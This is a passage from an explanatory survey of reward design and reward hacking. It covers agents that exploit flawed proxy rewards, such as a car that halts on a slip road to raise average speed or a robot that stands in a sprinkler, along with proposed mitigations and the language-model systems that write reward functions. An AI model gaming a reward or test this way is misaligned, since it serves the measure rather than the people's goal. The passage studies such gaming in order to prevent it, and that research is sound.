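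A rule defines what counts as success but not how much success is worth, so in Camacho and colleagues' method the designer also assigns a number to each rule. If the only route to the iron passes close to a zombie, those numbers determine whether the agent takes it.

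## When a nearly right reward produces bad behaviour, and how to allow for it

Limits and rules can bring a reward function closer to the goal, but they rarely make it match exactly. Most designers therefore use a proxy reward, which stands in for the goal and usually correlates with it. A proxy can guide an agent well for most of its training and then fail through what researchers call reward hacking, in which the agent finds behaviour that earns more reward but serves the goal worse.

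### A proxy that fails at the extreme

Suppose a city wants shorter journeys at a junction where a slip road joins a motorway. Speed is easier to measure than journey time, so the designer rewards the average speed of ten nearby cars. Nine are on the motorway, and an agent drives the tenth, which has to merge from the slip road. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a similar junction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The following table uses invented figures and assumes that every car has 10 km to travel.

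| What the agent does | Speed of motorway cars | Speed of agent's car | Average speed (proxy) | Average journey time (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges clumsily | 40 km/h | 30 km/h | 39 km/h | 15.5 min |
| Merges acceptably | 60 km/h | 50 km/h | 59 km/h | 10.2 min |
| Merges smoothly | 80 km/h | 70 km/h | 79 km/h | 7.6 min |
| Stops on the slip road | 100 km/h | 0 km/h | 90 km/h | 17.4 min |

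The last journey time assumes that the simulation ends after two hours. Without that limit, the agent's car would never arrive.

Among the three merges, a higher average speed always goes with a shorter journey, so the proxy has a perfect trajectory alignment coefficient of 1. Including the fourth run adds three pairs in the wrong order to the three in the right order, which lowers the coefficient to 0. A designer who sampled ordinary traffic would probably miss this, because human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road and stay there, whereas an agent that maximises average speed has an incentive to do so.

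### Why a small error can cause a large loss

The same thing can happen when a designer fits a reward function to data. Suppose the learned function is exactly right for 99.9% of the steps in the data, but gives 10 points for the other 0.1%, where the true reward is −10. The average error is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 points per step. But if an agent can repeat the misjudged step forever, it will, and its true reward will be −10 per step. If the step were a thousand times rarer in the data, the average error would fall to 0.00002, but the trained agent would behave just as badly.

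Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward function can be that accurate and still produce a bad policy. If the data cover every possible step, a small enough error guarantees a good policy, but how small it must be depends on the rarest steps. An average error of 0.001 could come from an error of a whole point on a step that makes up a thousandth of the data. Gleave and colleagues exploited this weakness with their Mirage reward, which was wrong only near a spot that the sampled agents rarely visited.

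### When two reward functions can never conflict

It would help to know which proxies are safe however hard an agent optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, an increase in the proxy return can never lower the true return.

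In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its total reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

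Leaving one room out of the reward was harmless when all three were equally valuable, but leaving out two was not. Ignoring differences in value was harmless unless the kitchen was worth more than the other two combined.

Even the harmless cases are harmless only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also choose at random. With the values in the first row, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has an expected proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 1.5. A robot that never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time has an expected return of 0.6 on both measures. The worse robot now has the higher proxy return, because the proxy assigns no value to the kitchen and even a slightly higher chance of a clean attic outweighs a clean kitchen.

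Two reward functions conflict if a change of policy can raise the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if an agent can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions, two reward functions always conflict unless they rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy reward, or nearly deterministic, are considered.

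Safe proxies do exist if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this result. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. On a line, any reward function that distinguishes between the policies ranks them from one end to the other, so two such functions either agree completely or conflict. The paper proves that an inaccurate simulator can also reverse the ranking of policies, even when the reward function is exactly right.

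These results set a very strict standard, because a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if they conflict only over behaviour that no agent would ever learn. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking based on the reward function alone, so they recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and testing a trained policy before using it.

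### Sudden drops as agents grew more capable

Pan and colleagues carried out an early systematic experiment on reward hacking. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, playing the video game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. Some proxies gave the right features the wrong weights, while others replaced one measure with another or covered too small an area. They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, where the largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

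| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true return fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | No |
| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes, suddenly |
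| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, but not suddenly |

At the motorway junction, smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging car instead. In the pandemic, larger networks imposed restrictions before many people were visibly ill. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging.

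Network size was one of several causes. With the Riverraid proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true return and then lowered it. In the traffic task, letting the agent control its acceleration more precisely lowered the true return while the proxy return stayed about the same.

A sudden drop in true return is hard to predict from smaller agents, because they may improve steadily up to the point of failure. The correlation between proxy and true returns was also a poor warning sign, since it was positive in most of the cases the researchers checked, including some where the true return fell.

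Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. One detector did this 88.9% of the time on a traffic task but 45.2% of the time on the pandemic task.

The researchers wrote the flawed proxies on purpose, so five failures out of nine doesn't estimate how often real designs fail. They also decided what counted as the true goal. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the total cost rose, which the researchers counted as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator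 with the roles reversed, treating health as the goal and cost as the proxy.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues later tested many more cases in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They generated small environments and pairs of random reward functions, then used one of each pair as the true reward and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. Random rewards may behave differently from ones that people write, but the result suggests that reward hacking does not require an elaborate loophole.

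Karwowski and colleagues attribute the fall to limits on what an agent can do. Spending more time in one state leaves less time for others. Early in training, an agent can often improve its return on both the proxy and the intended goal. Once it reaches a limit, it can gain more proxy reward only by giving something up, and what it gives up may matter more to the goal. They also derived a rule for when to stop training that provably avoids the fall.

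### Treating the written reward as evidence

A different approach is to change how the agent interprets the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments the designer had in mind. The written weights are w̃, the weights the designer really wants are w*, and the training environment is M. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in M:

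P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ(w̃, M))

Here φ(w̃, M) lists the average feature totals of an agent that follows the written reward in M. Multiplying these totals by the true weights gives the agent's expected true return. The number β sets how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ(w̃, M)) / Z(w*)

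P(w*) is the probability of w* before seeing the written reward. Z(w*) is the total of the exponential term over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without Z(w*), the method would favour weights that give every behaviour a high reward.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step on dirt. It can go round a lawn in six dirt steps or cross it in two dirt steps and two grass steps. The designer writes a penalty of 3 per grass step, so the robot goes round. The true penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The only other penalty the designer could have written was 1, which would have sent the robot across.

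- **If the true penalty is 1:** Going round is worth −6 and crossing is worth −4. With β = 1, the probability that the designer writes 3 is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 12%.
- **If the true penalty is 5:** Crossing is worth −12, so the probability that the designer writes 3 is 99.8%.

After seeing the written reward, the robot therefore gives a probability of 0.998/(0.998 + 0.119), or 89%, to a true penalty of 5.

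Now suppose the robot meets lava, which the training environment did not contain. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the calculation, and its probabilities stay as they were. Say that weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. The robot can take four dirt steps and one lava step, or make a detour of eight dirt steps. The written reward does not include lava, so a robot that takes it literally scores the lava route at −4 and the detour at −8, and walks into the lava.

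Uncertainty alone doesn't change this choice, because the average lava weight is 0 and the lava route still scores −4 on average. The robot also has to be cautious. If it plans for the worst plausible weight, the lava route scores −14 and the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also included 5% lava. In one version, the agent had two sensors that agreed on all familiar terrain, but one gave the same reading for lava as for the target. In a harder version, the agent received 50 numbers for each cell and no feature for lava. To simulate a designer who had forgotten that lava might exist, the researchers fitted the reward only to examples of dirt, grass and target. In both versions, cautious agents using inverse reward design avoided lava better than agents that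 took the reward literally.

All agents did much worse when the designer first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and then rewarded the classifier's output. Each lava cell had a chance of being mistaken for the target. None of the experiments used rewards written by people, so they don't test whether real designers make the kinds of mistake the formula assumes.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because a feature's zero point is usually arbitrary. If the robot compares every option with its starting position, it will tend to stay there whenever it is very uncertain.

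### Looking for places where the reward fails

A designer would often rather learn about lava before the robot meets it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) used the same model of the designer to choose which environment the designer should examine next. The best choice is the one that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the true weights the most:

value of an environment = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the designer's revision

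In the lava example, three equally likely weights give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. The robot would learn nothing about the weights from another lawn without lava. It could instead show the designer the map with the lava route, and the designer would write a reward that produces the best route. If that reward makes the robot avoid the lava, which has a probability of one in three, the weight must be −10 and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise, the weight could still be 0 or +10, which leaves 1 bit. The expected uncertainty falls to 0.67 bits, so showing the map provides about 0.92 bits of information on average.

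He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other cars and obstacles. Simulated designers produced better rewards with this method than when they were shown random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

The researchers then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest violations of seven checks for failures such as collisions and leaving the road. The method also found near misses that violated none of the checks, so searching only for violations would have overlooked them.

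The method can only propose environments that the simulator can produce, so the designer still won't see lava if nobody has added it to the simulator. In the Hungry Thirsty study, many participants wrote rewards that worked only in easy layouts. This kind of search could have shown them harder layouts, because those were already in the simulator.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a "base policy" that already behaves acceptably, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if its rewards have a positive correlation r with the true rewards over the steps that the base policy takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

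This definition fits the motorway example, where the correlation breaks down once the agent stops on the slip road. It excludes cases where the proxy was never reasonable, such as rewarding the opposite of the goal.

The researchers proved how far an agent can safely move away from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the improvement in average reward per step over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. To calculate it, the researcher divides the new policy's frequency for each step by the base policy's, averages these ratios over the new policy's steps, and subtracts 1. If a step takes up 1% of the base policy's time and the new policy spends 10% of its time on it, reducing everything else in proportion, χ² is 0.82.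 If the new policy spends all its time on that step, χ² is 99.

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.67)/0.8 = 0.41. If χ² rises to 5, the bound falls to −0.43, so the agent may be worse than the base policy. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty based on √χ² from the proxy return during training. They estimate χ² with a second neural network, trained to distinguish the agent's steps from the base policy's.

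The table gives the median true return in four tasks, where higher is better. In the fourth task, a robot is meant to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty on actions | Proxy with penalty on time use | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
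| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in every task. Penalising unusual actions prevented most of the damage but brought little or no improvement in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The insulin task shows why. Giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in behaviour, but over time it can move blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on how much time the agent spends in each state accounts for this, because the base policy rarely reaches those blood sugar levels.

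The penalty on actions in the table uses KL divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions and the usual choice when training language models on human feedback. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that, despite this penalty, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no true improvement if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not extremely rare. The penalty works if large errors are much rarer than this and unrelated to true quality.

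For example, suppose the reward overrates an output by a million points, and the base policy produces that output with a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds 1,000 points of proxy reward on average but increases the KL divergence by only about 0.02. The same change raises √χ² to about 1,000, so a penalty based on χ² could cancel the gain.

The results in the table somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true return, which a designer normally can't measure.

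### Planning for the worst reward that fits

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) keep the same definition but no longer optimise one fixed proxy. They consider every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For a given policy, the worst case has an exact formula:

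true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50, compared with 0.41 from the earlier bound. With χ² = 5, the guaranteed gain is −0.40 instead of −0.43. The improvement over the earlier bound is largest when the new policy changes little except to collect more proxy reward.

The value of r determines how cautious the agent is. The weight on the penalty relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r. Liu and colleagues used r = 0.3 for traffic, which gives a weight of 3.2, and r = 0.9 for insulin, which gives 0.48. They tried several values for each and kept the one with the best worst-case return, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r.

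The new agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method, while their true returns remained competitive. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the new agents were trained on that measure. A broader test sampled 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. Over a wide range of correlations, the new agents' returns were higher on average and varied less.

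Part of the improvement came from a better estimate of χ². Agents trained with the earlier method still took some steps that the base policy never takes, because the network that estimates χ² was undertrained. The earlier method also improved when Liu and colleagues trained that network for longer.

They also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This assumption rules out far-fetched worst cases and lets the designer see which features the agent is most vulnerable to. The version's advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

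### What caution costs

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good surprises. If the unknown terrain in the earlier example were worth +10, the direct route would score 6, but the cautious robot would still take the detour and score −8.

In the pandemic task, training on the true reward improved the return by 9.61 over the base policy, while training on the proxy with the penalty on time use improved it by 1.09, or about 11% as much. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the same penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement. The penalty therefore sacrifices little improvement when good behaviour resembles what the base policy already does, and much more when it doesn't. Under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent that does slightly better than a poor base policy has not hacked its reward, even if it could have done far better.

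Each method also relies on something that the designer may not have:

| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The agent knows which environments the designer had in mind, and some weighted sum of its features comes close to the true reward |
| Assisted reward design | The simulator can produce the environments in which the reward fails, and one reward function works in all of them |
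| Penalty on time use | The base policy is acceptable, and the proxy is correlated with the goal wherever that policy goes |
| Worst-case training | The same, and the designer can estimate the correlation |

Asking people about the behaviour in question can reduce the need for caution. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the proxy, then ask people whether a trajectory from this agent or one from a reference policy is better. They use the answers to train a correction, add it to the proxy, and repeat the process.

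At the motorway junction, a person would prefer the car to merge, but the proxy gives a higher return when it stops. The method could fix this by raising the reward for merging or lowering the reward for stopping. It favours lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. Where the proxy already matches the person's preferences, the method is meant to leave it unchanged.

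On the tasks of Pan and colleagues, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch and matched or outperformed the other methods tested. The reference policy doesn't have to be very good, so the method is useful where a penalty for leaving the base policy would hold the agent back. However, a computer model generated the preferences in these experiments. The designer also has to let the agent misbehave before anyone can object, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

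## Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write and revise reward functions that people used to write by hand. Most systems still use trial and error, training agents on many candidate functions to find out which ones work. EARS is different because it builds its reward function before any agent acts.

### The automated loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later systems follow. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates it with one round of a Eureka run, in which a simulated robot arm learned to press a button:

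1. The language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function. It then writes several candidate reward functions as short programs, eight in this run.
2. The system checks that each program runs. All eight did.
3. A separate agent trains on each candidate, here for a million steps.
4. The system scores each agent on the task metric. The best agent pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.
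5. Eureka keeps the reward function that produced the best agent and discards the others. It shows the language model how each term of the winning formula changed during training, and the model writes new versions for the next round.

The original system used GPT-4 to write 16 candidate reward functions per round for five rounds. It repeated this search five times per task, for a total of 400 candidates. Writing many candidates at once protects against coding errors. If half of all candidates failed to run, all 16 in a round would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds.

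The report on each term matters because a success rate alone doesn't show why a reward function failed. If the term for reaching the button rises during training but the term for pressing it stays flat, the model can use that difference to choose which term to change. Without these reports, Eureka's average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's reward functions trained better agents on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks than reward functions written by the researchers who designed the tasks. The comparison favours Eureka because its search selected reward functions using the metric that decided the comparison, but it also favours the researchers because the learning algorithm kept settings chosen to suit their reward functions.

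Eureka automates the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, so it also depends on having the right task metric. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not fully match what people want, so they also tried using a person's written comments instead of the metric to teach a simulated humanoid to run. This humanoid ran a little more slowly than the one from the original search, but its gait was steadier, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

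### Judging behaviour from video

Some systems work without access to the task metric. In the Reward Design Agent (RDA) of Lee and colleagues, a model that can interpret video evaluates the trained agents instead. RDA divides the instruction into subtasks, and the model scores each one from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score, then revises both the subtasks and the code.

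In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The success measure depended only on where the package ended up, and a robot trained with Eureka's reward function threw it there. An early RDA agent leaned on the package with its torso. After feedback from the video model that the hands had only weak contact, RDA multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact values, which range from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The robot now gets no reward for moving the package forward if either hand has no contact.

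The RDA agent completed this task reliably early in the search, when its score for following the instruction was only 0.30. Task success alone would have given no reason to continue the search, but further rounds raised the instruction-following score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark's hand-written reward.

Across four whole-body tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following instructions, Eureka scored 0.47, and the hand-written rewards scored 0.25. However, Eureka succeeded slightly more often than RDA. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the difference in instruction-following scores was small, with RDA at 0.95 and Eureka at 0.87.

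However, GPT-4.1 assigned these scores by watching videos of the agents and comparing them with the instructions. RDA had selected its reward functions in much the same way, using GPT-5, so it had optimised something close to the final measure.

### How reliable the video judges are

Video judges can catch gross errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions a generated reward function that was meant to make a robot fold a chair but encouraged it to unfold it. Subtler failures are harder to detect. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 watched 100 clips of real robots, half of them successful, and agreed with the human verdict on 78 of them.

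Recorded data can be more useful than video for comparing agents. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a model's comparisons of racing agents matched people's 63% of the time with video alone, 71% with recorded data alone, and 74% with both.

How accurate an automatic evaluator needs to be depends on its use. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ones ranked whole runs well enough to select or filter them. But their moment-by-moment scores followed how far a run had progressed more closely than whether the task's conditions were met. None of the evaluators signalled when the camera had missed the decisive view.

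These findings favour RDA's approach over using a video model's scores directly as rewards. RDA only has to pick the best of several finished agents, whereas an agent that trains on the scores can learn to exploit their errors. Those errors can still affect selection, though. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared a video judge's ratings with benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average for high-scoring agents, nearly twice as much as for weaker agents, while human ratings differed from it by about 0.23 at every level. The judge was therefore least reliable at the end of a search, when it had to distinguish good agents from very good ones.

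### Choosing which reward functions to develop

Eureka builds on only the best reward function from each round. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that this wastes useful parts of the other candidates. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions in 13 groups. The language model creates a new function by changing one term of an existing function or combining the best terms of two. The new function stays if its score is at least its group's average.

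Hazra and colleagues also object to Eureka's need for a task metric, because a designer who could write a good metric could probably write a good reward function too. The objection is strong for driving, where good behaviour is hard to define, but weaker for pressing a button. A program can easily check whether the button is down, but that check alone may be too sparse a reward to learn from.

REvolve scores agents by human judgement. In each round, ten people each compared 20 pairs of videos and marked what they liked or wanted improved. The system converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and passed their comments to the language model.

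Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all the reward functions in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. To decide which function to revise next, RF-Agent calculates a priority for each one:

priority = value + λ × (√(2 log(N + 1) / n) + self-rating)

The value reflects the task scores of the function and its descendants, rescaled between 0 and 1. N is the number of visits to the parent function, and n is the number of visits to this one. The self-rating is the language model's estimate of how promising the function is. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so RF-Agent explores widely at first and later concentrates on the kinds of functions that have worked.

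For example, suppose function A has a value of 0.8 after eight visits and function B has a value of 0.5 after one visit. If we leave out the self-rating, λ = 0.5 gives A a priority of 1.18 and B a priority of 1.57, so RF-Agent revises B. With λ = 0.1, the priorities are 0.88 for A and 0.71 for B, so RF-Agent revises A.

The Gran Turismo system uses no task metric during its search. Its alignment filter leaves five candidate reward functions per round. A model compares every pair of the agents trained on these functions, and a statistical method turns the ten comparisons into a ranking. A person then watches only the top-ranked agent and writes a comment for the next round.

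Each of these projects reported that its system outperformed earlier ones. Gao and colleagues compared their system, RF-Agent, with Eureka and an automatic version of REvolve on seven tasks, allowing each system 80 reward functions. On a scale where 1 matches the human-written rewards, RF-Agent averaged 1.70, REvolve 0.67 and Eureka 0.63 when a small language model wrote the code. With a stronger model, they averaged 2.68, 2.03 and 2.00 respectively, so RF-Agent's proportional lead was much smaller.

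### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Such results are hard to compare because each project used its own language model, tasks and training procedure. *A Bird's-Eye View*, from October 2026, addresses this with a benchmark called BIRD, which represents 14 published methods as different settings of one shared program. The researchers compared six of them: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, RDA, R* and CARD. Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward functions for all six. Every method trained 40 agents per search except CARD, which trained four.

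REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the remaining one, HumanoidBench. No other method consistently outperformed the rest, so the comparison didn't reproduce the large advantage RF-Agent had in its own paper. However, RF-Agent ran for five rounds instead of its usual 11, and Eureka and REvolve had eight candidates per round instead of 16. REvolve also used benchmark scores here in place of human judgements, so its success isn't evidence for or against the value of human feedback.

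The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the saved version of an agent that earned the most reward, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

About one of the 30 tests could appear to succeed by chance, so even this short list may include a false positive. More elaborate ideas, such as dividing the population into separate groups as REvolve does, showed no clear benefit when added to other methods.

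The researchers also built two simple recipes. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks and arrived at ERA-U, which adds five features. In ERA-U, the language model describes its design before writing code, and the system evaluates each agent's best saved version. The video judge gives continuous scores and receives recorded data as well as pictures. The system keeps its current reward function until a new one beats it. The second recipe, ERA-S, is the same except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal instead of the video judge's ratings.

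Across 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and excluding the tasks used to develop them did not change these ranks. ERA-S clearly outperformed REvolve, and ERA-U clearly outperformed RDA. Simple features can therefore match or beat more complex searches, at least on robot tasks with this language model and about 40 agents per search.

Revising reward functions in response to feedback seems to help mainly when the first attempts haven't already solved the task. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates produced better reward functions than a single round of 32. BIRD later tested different ways of dividing 16 candidates between rounds on ten robot-arm tasks. The division made little difference on seven of them, but a single round did worst on three of the harder tasks.

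Newer systems add to the search. *R²E* (2026) keeps a permanent pool of the best reward functions so that one bad round doesn't erase earlier progress. The ERA recipes do something similar by keeping the current best function until another beats it. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), a coding agent decides how many candidates to write at each attempt. BIRD found little benefit from varying that number on a fixed schedule, but it didn't test letting an agent choose.

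### High scores and human judgement

Two of the BIRD researchers rated 257 video clips of trained agents to find out whether higher scores meant better behaviour. They judged whether the agent had completed the task and, for most clips, whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. The table shows how closely their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores.

| Group of tasks | What the agent controls | Rank correlation |
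|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm that handles objects | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | Simple simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot that assists a patient | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid that walks or crawls | 0.26 |

The worst mismatch was on HumanoidBench. Of 67 trained agents, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward function supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed wildly. Two hand-written policies, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place, earned a comparable reward. The reference reward therefore failed to distinguish walking from much stranger behaviour.

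In an Assistax task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The agent scored poorly on a separate Assistax measure meant to capture patients' preferences.

Both raters were authors of the paper. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). The HumanoidBench result is less vulnerable to these problems, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings there were the lowest possible. But it covers only two tasks, and an instruction to walk doesn't necessarily require a human gait. Unnatural success was also less common overall. Across all groups, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings.

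The low correlation on Assistax may also be partly due to mistakes by the raters. They often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient, and they gave higher completion ratings than the benchmark did.

The study didn't compare these agents with others trained on human-written rewards, so it doesn't show that language models write worse reward functions than people do. Lee and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since the hand-written rewards scored lowest for following instructions on both sets of tasks.

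### Will stronger search make the problem worse?

The BIRD researchers expect stronger search to widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. They have good reason to expect this, because a better search finds more ways to raise the score, including ways the designer would reject. Pan and colleagues also found that more capable agents sometimes exploited flawed rewards that weaker agents had not.

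BIRD also measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward function and the reference reward. On Meta-World, the distances were around 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions, but they rose slightly over five rounds. A smaller distance didn't predict a higher score. The search found reward functions that trained better agents but were no closer to the benchmark's own statement of the task. The researchers didn't measure whether naturalness fell as search became stronger, so their prediction remains untested.

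The best evidence that human feedback helps comes from the racing game Gran Turismo. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. A run counted as valid if its final agent spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five agents trained on Sony's expert-designed reward.

| Version of the system | Reward functions written per round | Human comments | Valid runs |
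|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| One candidate at a time | 1 | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| Fully automatic | 10 | No | 3 of 10 |

A narrow search with a human comment each round produced more valid agents than a search ten times as wide without comments. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, so comments from other people might help less, but the method takes very little of their time.

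Hazra and colleagues tested human feedback with both REvolve and Eureka. A new group of people then compared the best agents from each version:

| Task | REvolve, human feedback | REvolve, automatic | Eureka, human feedback | Eureka, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 |
| Humanoid running | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 |

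Human feedback led to a higher Elo rating in all six comparisons. On the standard Elo scale, the differences mean that people would prefer the agent trained with human feedback about 57% to 67% of the time. These agents also did better on the hand-written task metric, even though the automatic versions had used that metric to select their reward functions. Each method was run only twice, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

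These results are consistent with the BIRD researchers' prediction, which applies to searches that leave human expectations out of the feedback. They suggest that even occasional human comments can correct faults that a metric misses. But people can only correct faults they notice. Someone watching a video would object to a flailing humanoid, but might not realise that a robot scratching someone's arm was pressing hard enough to cause severe pain. To correct that fault, the designer would need to show the reviewer the force readings or write a limit on force into the reward function.

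## Checking the tests and rubrics that reward language models

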